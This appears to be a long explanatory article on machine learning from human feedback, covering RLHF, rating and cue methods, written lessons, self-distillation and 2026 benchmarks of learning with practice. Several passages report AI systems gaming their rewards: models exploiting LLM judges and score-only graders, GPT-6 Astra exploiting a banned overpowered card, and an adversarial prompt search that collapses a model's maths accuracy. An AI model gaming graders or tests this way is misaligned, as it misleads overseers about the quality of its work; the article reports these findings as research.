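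Most of the saving came from the reward model. To choose informative clips, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When the researchers collected them all early in training, a program that played Pong learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so its rallies could go on almost forever. The third approach became important with language models, which learn from huge amounts of unrated text before anyone judges their answers.

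RLHF of this kind combines the two views of feedback. It trains a reward model using people's choices as evidence about what they want, then uses that model's output as a reward for the learner to maximize. A mistake in the reward model can therefore bring back a loop that nobody intended.

Unlike praise and criticism, comparisons also can't show whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1. If both clips last k steps, adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises both totals by kc and leaves the predicted choice the same. This matters when the learner can end the task, because it will delay the end if steps are worth +1 and hurry towards it if they are worth −1. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the learner's behaviour because such endings reveal information about the task, but this also kept the problem out of their experiments.

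### Are people noisy maximisers?

The formula for predicting choices assumes that a person adds up the reward in each clip and picks the larger total, with occasional slips when the totals are close. Researchers call this a noisily optimal chooser. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes a common alternative in which the slips follow a bell curve, but it also assumes that people try to choose the higher total.

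People's choices depart systematically from this formula. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every square it crosses. In one clip it drives three squares towards the customer, and in another it drives three squares away. Both totals are −3, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but nearly everyone would prefer the first. In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Their model fitted people's choices better than the formula did in a simple driving game. It also resembles COACH's assumption, since both treat feedback as a judgement of the decision rather than of the rewards within a clip.

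Other models come from behavioural economics. Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and misjudge probabilities. Bıyık and his colleagues have used it to interpret feedback to robots. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built a version of it into KTO, a training method for language models that only needs each answer to be labelled good or bad. KTO matched or beat training on comparisons between answers for models with 1 to 30 billion weights.

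But an approximate model of people can still be useful. The backflip experiment worked with the simple formula because random errors mostly average out over hundreds of comparisons. More data doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, though. If people consistently prefer confident answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will learn to reward confidence.

Many published results can't show how much this matters because they don't involve people. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024 found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on anyone but themselves. Most experiments use a program that compares clips by their true score, which is the behaviour the formula assumes.

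### Getting more from each response

In *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), Michael Littman, who worked on both the dog experiments and COACH, calls the amount of data that reinforcement learning systems need "exhausting". He doesn't expect warehouses of practising robots to solve the problem for household robots, because homes contain too many special cases. A robot that learns from its owner would have to learn much more from each response, and researchers have recently tried several ways to make that possible.

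The simplest way to collect praise and criticism is to ask for a rating. Asking someone to compare two clips provides at most one bit of information, and the person has to watch both. If both are terrible, the person can't say so. Kharyal and colleagues instead ask people to rate one clip at a time on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and corrects the reward model if the ranking doesn't match the grades. It doesn't assume that a "good" clip is any particular number of points better than a "neutral" one.

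Eight people gave 100 ratings per task for simulated robots. They chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 grades, so a rating could carry at most 2 to 3.6 bits, depending on the scale. The ratings carried less than that because people used the grades unevenly, and some grades contained a single clip. R4, which learned from these ratings, still learned faster and reached higher scores than an older rating method on both tasks. The participants found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. R4 also equalled or beat three comparison methods on six other tasks, but those tests used simulated ratings. Nobody in the study gave both ratings and comparisons, so the study doesn't show which works better with real people.

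R4 also allows for changing standards. Early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is poor, R4 can use several grades for different kinds of poor performance. It merges them once better clips appear. COACH was also developed because trainers judge a learner by a different standard after seeing it improve.

Relative cues contain more information than ratings because they indicate which way to change. A cue such as "more to the left" is partly instruction, though it doesn't specify the right action. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, trained a network, φ, to predict these cues and used it to adjust an action a several times before the robot carried it out:

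a ← a + φ(s, a)

In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the practice a program needed by about a third. Simple scores needed five times as many labels to have the same effect. For a four-legged robot navigating to a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, while scores took almost ten times as many. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels on this task, but they require someone who can control the robot. The teachers in these comparisons were programs that always identified the better direction. People sometimes confuse left and right, so their cues may have a smaller advantage. The researchers also used human cues to train a navigation policy for a real robot, but they did not repeat the comparison.

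Some researchers are trying to train machines without deliberate feedback. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a network to estimate from scalp recordings the probability p that the person had noticed an error. They gave a reward of 1 − p to a robot arm that had to move a can past several obstacles.

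| Reward during training | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Only for finishing, with penalties for collisions | 0% |
| The same, plus the brain signal | 39% |
| The same, plus a detailed hand-written reward | 54% |

The network judged the recordings correctly 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people, so a fairly unreliable signal was enough to help. But the arm was simulated, and instead of having people watch it learn, the researchers replayed old recordings of people watching a different robot. The experiment therefore shows that a reward this noisy can be useful, but it doesn't show that a person's brain would provide it during hours of training. People may also stop reacting to a mistake once they expect it. And because the response is involuntary, a teacher can't use it to encourage a clumsy first attempt, as people do when they praise a beginner.

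Other work goes further than SABL. When someone grabs a robot's arm or presses the emergency stop, older methods treat this only as a penalty. Bıyık describes methods that also consider when the person stepped in and when they chose not to. An owner who watches a robot carry a full glass across the room and does nothing probably approves of how the robot is doing it, provided they are paying attention.

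Some feedback would be ambiguous even if a machine could read approval and disapproval perfectly. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that feedback can be about a particular action, a misunderstood goal, a general preference or a limit on what the system may do. Suppose an AI assistant cancels a meeting and its user objects. The user might have wanted to keep that meeting, might dislike cancelling at short notice, or might not want the assistant to cancel anything without asking. Each case calls for a different change in the assistant's behavior, but a score of −1 is the same for all three. A person in the assistant's place would usually ask the user what was wrong.

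## Do machines learn more from words than from scores?

If the user explains why the assistant should have left the meeting alone, the explanation contains much more information than a score of −1. Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. If a learner succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

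A pass/fail verdict carries 1 bit of information on average when the pass rate is 50%. At a 1% pass rate, the average falls to about 0.08 bits because failure is almost always expected. A success would carry 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A comment that names one of 16 equally likely mistakes carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, about as much as 50 verdicts at a 1% pass rate.

But a learner doesn't learn from every bit it receives. A hundred random digits carry 332 bits but would teach a student nothing about algebra. "Your loop runs one step too far" helps only a learner that knows what a loop is. The training method can also waste information. GRPO takes in one number per attempt, so it can't use a comment. Sometimes a single bit is enough, as when a learner has worked out two complete plans and only needs to know which one is right.

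### Supervision through a straw

The shortage of information is worst for long attempts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that in the first stage of training, a language model gets information from every token it predicts. At about 4 bits per token, 5,000 tokens of text provide about 20,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on a 5,000-token attempt at a maths problem provides at most 1 bit.

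Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, called reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He describes a model that attempts one maths problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He says a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review which parts had gone well.

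The noise he describes is real, but it mostly slows training rather than leading it to the wrong result. A mistake that lowers the chance of success appears more often in failed attempts, so over enough attempts training makes it rarer. But an unnecessary step that does no harm can persist. He also overestimates people. Collins's work suggests that they strengthen some of their own mistakes, and they can't easily review a skill they can't put into words, such as sorting by a diagonal boundary.

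One remedy is to have a second language model judge each step, but Karpathy warns that the model in training will soon find bad answers that the judge scores highly. In one case he recalls, the judge gave full marks to solutions that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh".

### Lessons that stay in the input

A simpler way to use words is to add them to the model's input without changing its weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a language model attempt a task, then write down what had gone wrong and what to do instead. The model's input for the next attempt included up to three of these lessons.

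They tested this on 134 household tasks in a text game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. With the lessons, the agent had solved 130 of them after 12 rounds of retries, while an agent without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions about Wikipedia articles, writing a lesson raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than just showing the model its previous attempt. The agents retried the same tasks, so these results don't show that they got better at new ones.

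In both tests, the model received a signal that it had failed but no comment. It wrote the lesson itself from that signal, the record of the attempt and what it already knew, so the extra 8 points came from its own ability to work out its mistake.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used written lessons to improve a system's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. GEPA runs the system on a few training tasks and collects a full record of each attempt, along with its score and any text the scoring produced, such as an error message. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and scores it on a separate validation set. To start the next round, GEPA randomly picks a prompt from those with the best score so far on at least one validation task, favoring prompts that lead on many.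 This stops the search from getting stuck on one early success.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
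| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average, and most of those were for checking prompts rather than learning from mistakes. On four of the tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from between 6 and 179 rollouts.

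However, GRPO did surprisingly badly here. It gained 1 point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts and lost 1 on IFBench, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap. GRPO did clearly better on AIME. You can explain in a prompt what a good search query looks like, but it seems harder to write instructions that make a model better at competition maths.

Words in the input can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for instructions that would make a model fail without contradicting the task. GEPA found a prompt that mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

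### Why Patel wants the lessons in the weights

Patel thinks written lessons can't replace training. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another essay from June 2026, he imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. He argues that none of the students will learn to play, however many of them do this.

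Patel also doubts that more RLVR will be enough to make models good at everything else, as AI companies are betting. He argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Programming is like this, but running a business or winning an election isn't. He thinks this helps explain why models were slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but a shop will block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page.

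His other evidence is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long inputs if they trained on short ones. Patel wonders how skills from office tasks could carry over to building a company if they don't even carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and calls the matter an open empirical question.

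A very long input could in principle hold months of experience, but it would take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that one model, Llama 3 70B, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its input. In training, it has only 0.075 bits of weights for each token it learns from, about 35 million times less. He argues that people don't keep a full transcript of their working lives either, but compress it into skills and intuitions. Karpathy suggests that some of this happens during sleep.

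### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation is a way to do this compression, and the method Patel discusses at most length. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version called SDPO. The model, as student, answers a question. It then acts as teacher, with the feedback on that answer added to its input, and if another attempt at the same question succeeded, the teacher sees that attempt too. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, now that it has seen the feedback. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. In effect, each possible token gets its own advantage:

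A(token) = log [ P(token, with the feedback) / P(token, without it) ]

In the paper's example, a user wants a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage of "+ 1" is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, while the correct tokens around it have advantages near zero. GRPO would have penalized every token in the answer equally.

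The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 27.9% before training, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the researchers averaged the teacher's verdicts into one number per answer, SDPO lost some of its advantage but still beat GRPO, so the detail in the verdicts explained only part of the gain. Combining error messages with the model's own correct answers also helped. Part-way through training, the model scored 39.9% with only the error messages, 42.6% with only the correct answers, and 48.3% with both.

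SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback in its input. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its lead grew with model size.

The programming results have a serious weakness. SDPO was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with only the test cases changed, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in October in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* They split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 training steps.

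| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

So SDPO learned the answers to its practice problems but didn't get better at programming. With longer training, GRPO overtook it even on the practice problems for both Qwen models. In science, SDPO generalised to new questions in the same subject about as well as GRPO on average. But training on one subject with SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects and on tool use by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

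The original paper reported little forgetting, with an average loss of about 1 point on three general tests. Both findings can be true because the tests were different, but a developer who wants a model to learn from every user would have to worry about the larger losses.

SDPO can also be used to solve one hard problem by learning from repeated failures at it, and the criticism doesn't affect this use. In a very small test, on nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time. Keeping the feedback in the input succeeded 36% of the time, less often than trying again without feedback (42%). The input filled up after about 1,000 attempts, so the model had to drop its oldest feedback, while SDPO could keep storing feedback in the weights.

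### Is the knowledge in the feedback or in the model?

If self-distillation works because the teacher sees useful information, hiding that information should remove the gain. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this on a related method, in which the teacher sees a worked solution to a maths problem. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, one with a teacher that saw the right solutions, one with a teacher that saw solutions to different problems, and one with a teacher that saw none. Their average scores on three maths competitions were 65.0%, 65.1% and 65.3% respectively, compared with 63.1% before training.

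In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of someone else's reasoning. A smaller Qwen model improved by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to another problem and 3.1 with a polished solution. The 1.3-point advantage of the polished solution over no reference could be chance once we allow for the six comparisons. In a second model, the full reasoning added 2 points early in training, but with further training the model scored lower than the untrained model with every version.

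The gains seem to come from a difference in how the teacher and student answered. Both models can reason at length before answering, but in these experiments only the teacher did. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the untrained model had never solved directly but solved 62% of the time when it reasoned first. Training made existing ability easier to use, much as DeepSeek's researchers concluded about GRPO.

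Feedback may still be useful, and these methods may simply fail to use it. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training objective leaves much of a comment's advice unused and also teaches the student teacher preferences unrelated to the comment. To isolate what the comment changed, they compare the teacher's predictions before and after it reads the comment. They report better results on knowledge and agent tasks.

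Other work from the second half of 2026 is also more encouraging. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trained an agent to predict how its environment would respond, and found that this helped it learn from the responses. But when trained on prediction without self-distillation, the agent did worse than before training. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), a model wrote comments on its own answers and learned from them without losing older abilities, provided the researchers chose the right learning rate. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent methods that combine comments with ordinary rewards. If a comment helps the model improve a failed answer, the model learns from the improved answer.

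### Expert comments on stories and research plans

All these tests used tasks with checkable answers. Comments should matter more where no program can judge the work and experts have little time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two such tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed assessment and giving a score.

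The expert couldn't grade everything, so a copy of the weaker model did the routine grading. Training against this grader works until reward hacking sets in and the expert's opinion of the work starts to fall. At that point the researchers stopped, collected new comments from the expert, used them to correct the grader and continued. (The fine-tuned graders held up better, so they updated those on a fixed schedule.)

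To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained the writers directly on the expert's scores. This took around 100,000 graded outputs and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that improvement each method achieved with fewer graded outputs.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader without expert comments | 8% | 39% |
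| Rewriting the writer's prompt, as in GEPA | 0% | 25% |
| Comments turned into a marking guide in the grader's input | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Comments used to fine-tune the grader's weights | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The first marking guide helped the story writer, but later revisions added almost nothing. For research plans, the guides worked no better than giving the grader no guide. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the grader's input mostly failed too, although separate examples for each story topic worked about as well as a guide. Each guide drew on comments about only ten outputs, and the expert spent most of the effort choosing between guides and checking whether training had gone too far. Picking the most informative outputs for comment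 made no difference, and Christiano and colleagues similarly had mixed results when they chose clips by disagreement.

Ye and Benton also compared words with scores. They trained one story grader only on the expert's scores, using as many assessments as their most thorough version with comments. The writer learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Graders that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as graders that learned from both. This is the best evidence that comments contain something scores don't, but some of the advantage may come from reasoning before grading, because the score-only grader produced a number directly while the others wrote out an assessment first.

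The experiments have other limits. The expert was a language model, which may be more consistent than a human expert. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even the marking guides for stories took about 3,000 expert assessments, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each.

### Notes for the next student

Patel's saxophone example is a good guide to when words help, but it proves less than he suggests, because the next student can benefit from written notes. People who had read the manual for Frostbite scored five times as much on their first attempt as people who hadn't. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to develop prompts for Qwen3-8B, then gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

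The notes helped most when the learner was missing a fact about the task, such as what to search for next. They helped less with competition maths and did not help with Qwen's short stories, where the model had to get better at something it already understood. Learning to play the saxophone clearly belongs in this second group, as does learning the diagonal boundary.

Hübotter and colleagues call learning from detailed feedback "arguably closer to human cognition" than learning from a binary reward. The feedback is closer to what people receive, and students also gain more from corrective feedback than from rewards and punishments. But this doesn't show that the learning itself is similar. The closest machine equivalent of Schmidt's delayed tests is to remove the detailed feedback and set new problems of the same kind. SDPO failed that test in programming, while the third of people who mastered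 Nam and McClelland's Sudoku technique passed a similar one.

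## Do today's AI systems improve with practice as people do?

Several other tests from 2026 measure how much a model improves while it works on an unfamiliar task, without changing its weights. Most of them compare the model's results with those of people doing the same task.

A model with fixed weights can improve only through what remains in its input. That depends partly on the harness, the software that passes the model's moves to the task, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier interaction stays in the input.

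### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to compare how people and AI systems learn new things. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press up to five keys, click a square or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

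The games' designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". People therefore can't use much of the knowledge that made Dubey's platform game easy, though they can still use basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with people:

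level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. If the ratio of human to model actions weren't squared, the model that needs 20 would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. ARC Prize also caps the score for any level at 115%, to limit the effect of a lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

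This formula makes low scores easy to misread. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using 3.65 times as many actions as people, would score 0.5% overall. Official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4% for that level. A model therefore can't finish a level in 100 actions in those runs if people need 10.

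ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the human numbers. About ten members of the public tried each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the standard. But on one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was right, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest route, so a single lucky run could set a standard that good players missed. ARC Prize now uses the median player among those who finished the level (the third best if four finished). This change and a rise in the cap from 100% to 115% together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

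The foundation describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It revised or dropped games that fell short. But people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, and only 2 of 14 on one of them. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, and the average participant would have scored well below that.

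### From under 1% to 99.9%

The first programs to make progress on these games relied mostly on search. A small network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the picture won a preview contest in summer 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying as many actions as it could. When ARC Prize launched the full set in March 2026, the leading language models scored less than 1%.

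| Date | System | Games | What the system could use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden | Its own notes | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hidden | Its own notes | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Hidden | Its own notes | 0.20% |
| July 2026 | Tycho | Public | Custom tools | 100% (self-reported) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Its own notes | 62.7% |
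| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The July result isn't comparable with the others. Anyone can play the public games, so developers can build what they learn into their tools. ARC Prize wrote a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize lists custom systems separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and doesn't check most of the scores there.

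Custom tools can help on games their makers haven't seen, but not reliably. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game and stayed at 0% on another. Several of the best entries, including Tycho, have the model write a small program that simulates the game, check the program's predictions against what has already happened, and use it to plan. EMPA learned in a similar way, but its designers had to supply the language of possible rules.

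GPT-6 Astra did not need special tools to score well on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of official run. In the standard run, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other run used OpenAI's features for long conversations, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and compress it when it grows too long. This raised the best score to 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

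Memory matters most when the model reasons less before each move. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98.0% with OpenAI's features. The standard score therefore depends heavily on how well a model writes down what it knows, not only on whether it can work out the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of run.

With OpenAI's features and the maximum amount of reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games, because models would need to explore more. But once a leading model understood a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. The best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 to have a person try one.

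### Ten rounds of a board game

In ARC-AGI-3, people play each game only once, so the test measures how fast someone learns within a game. The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models also improve when they play the same game many times. The benchmark uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and nearly all of it is text on cards, so difficulty interpreting images is not much of a handicap. The benchmark covers the first five days of the story, which take an experienced player two to four hours and contain 21 objectives.

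Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the first results, from July. Models had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives.

Most of the models' trouble was tactical. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when none are left. Random play loses 3.5 cards to damage per round and an expert loses 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, so their days lasted about 8 rounds instead of 15. The models also explored too little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but the models used their favourite of 32 basic deck types in at least half of their practice games.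 Written advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI then tested people under similar conditions. According to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the developers recruited 15 participants from their personal and professional networks, and 2 dropped out. The rest earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They got a bonus for scoring 10 or more, which at the time meant beating the AI systems. They could play ten times, and the better of their last two scores counted, as it now does for models. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

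The gains from practice are harder to compare than the scores because Epoch AI measures the starting score differently for people and models. For a person, it subtracts the better of the first two scores from the better of the last two. For a model, it instead subtracts the result of a separate test with only two playthroughs, in which the model knows that it must score at once. If a person and a model could each score 6 at the start by playing for points, but scored only 4 while exploring and reached 11 by the end, the person's gain would be 7 and the model's would be 5.

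Epoch AI accepts that this may inflate human gains, but thinks the effect is small because nobody in the recordings seemed to sacrifice an early game. Some participants had played *Earthborne Rangers* before, so they had less to learn, which biases the measured gains downward. The size of the human gain is uncertain because there were only 13 participants and they can't be retested as beginners.

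In the July results, the models' gains were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to a summary in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page about one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had found the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the benchmark is supposed to measure.

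By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from ten playthroughs in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. Newer models have done better. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Calling them the first is a little surprising given Opus 5.5's gain, though that gain came from a single setting. If the human formula does overstate people's progress, these three models may be even closer to people than the title suggests.

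The settings of the harness can affect a model's score as much as practice does. When the conversation reaches a set length, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the model loses any detail that isn't in the summary or its own notes. In August, Epoch AI compared a limit of 250,000 tokens with a much higher one. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower limit, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. These differences equal 2.5 to 2.8 objectives, about as large as most of the gains from practice in October.

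### Rules that defy common sense

A model that improves at a board game may be remembering similar games instead of learning from the one it is playing. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tried to rule this out with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new and often contradict common sense. In an office game, for instance, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player get promoted, while working hard doesn't.

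The player receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and gets a score at the end of each round. Fifteen games last five rounds. The other five are harder, last ten rounds, and together make up half of the overall result. Li and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and reported four measures. "Best" is the highest score in any round, and "average" is the mean score across all rounds. "Gain" is the average of the last few rounds minus the average of the first few, and "slope" is the points gained per round, according to a straight line fitted to the scores.

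| Player | Best | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 | +5.54 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
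| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | +5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

The top students reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 had a higher average. Which of them improved more also depends on whether improvement is measured by gain or by slope. When progress is steady, the gain is about three times the slope in the short games and seven times the slope in the long ones, so fast improvement in the short games produces a high slope without an equally high gain.

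For the human rows, Li and colleagues chose the students with the highest peak scores from the 21 to 30 college students who played each game, so these rows don't represent typical people. The top row may combine several students, because a different one could be best at each game. Choosing the highest peaks also favors lucky players. If 25 equally skilled players had peak scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would still be about 20 points above the average. The models' figures are averages over three trials, with no such selection. Even so, the top five students had a lower average peak than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

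Li and colleagues also found that, in games that stayed the same from round to round, the top three students varied their actions more than agents did. Consecutive rounds had a similarity of 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. This could mean that people recover better from setbacks by trying something different. But the students were chosen for their high peak scores, which favours people who happened to set new personal bests, and the agents included weak ones.

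The logs contain clearer examples of agents that gave up exploring. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that the more valuable gems were impossible to make, and kept making the ones it knew. In another run, it had worked out which rooms of a haunted inn were dangerous for which guests, but it assigned rooms in the order guests arrived, leaving no safe room for a later guest. It planned ahead in the next round. Agents did better than people at long sequences of actions and exact calculation. In a game about inferring a hidden formula, they wrote programs to test their guesses, while some students stopped testing.

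### Is it better to keep the whole record?

Several methods condense a model's experience into advice. In Reflexion, for example, the model writes lessons after each attempt. Li and colleagues compared such methods with putting the full record of earlier rounds into the model's input.

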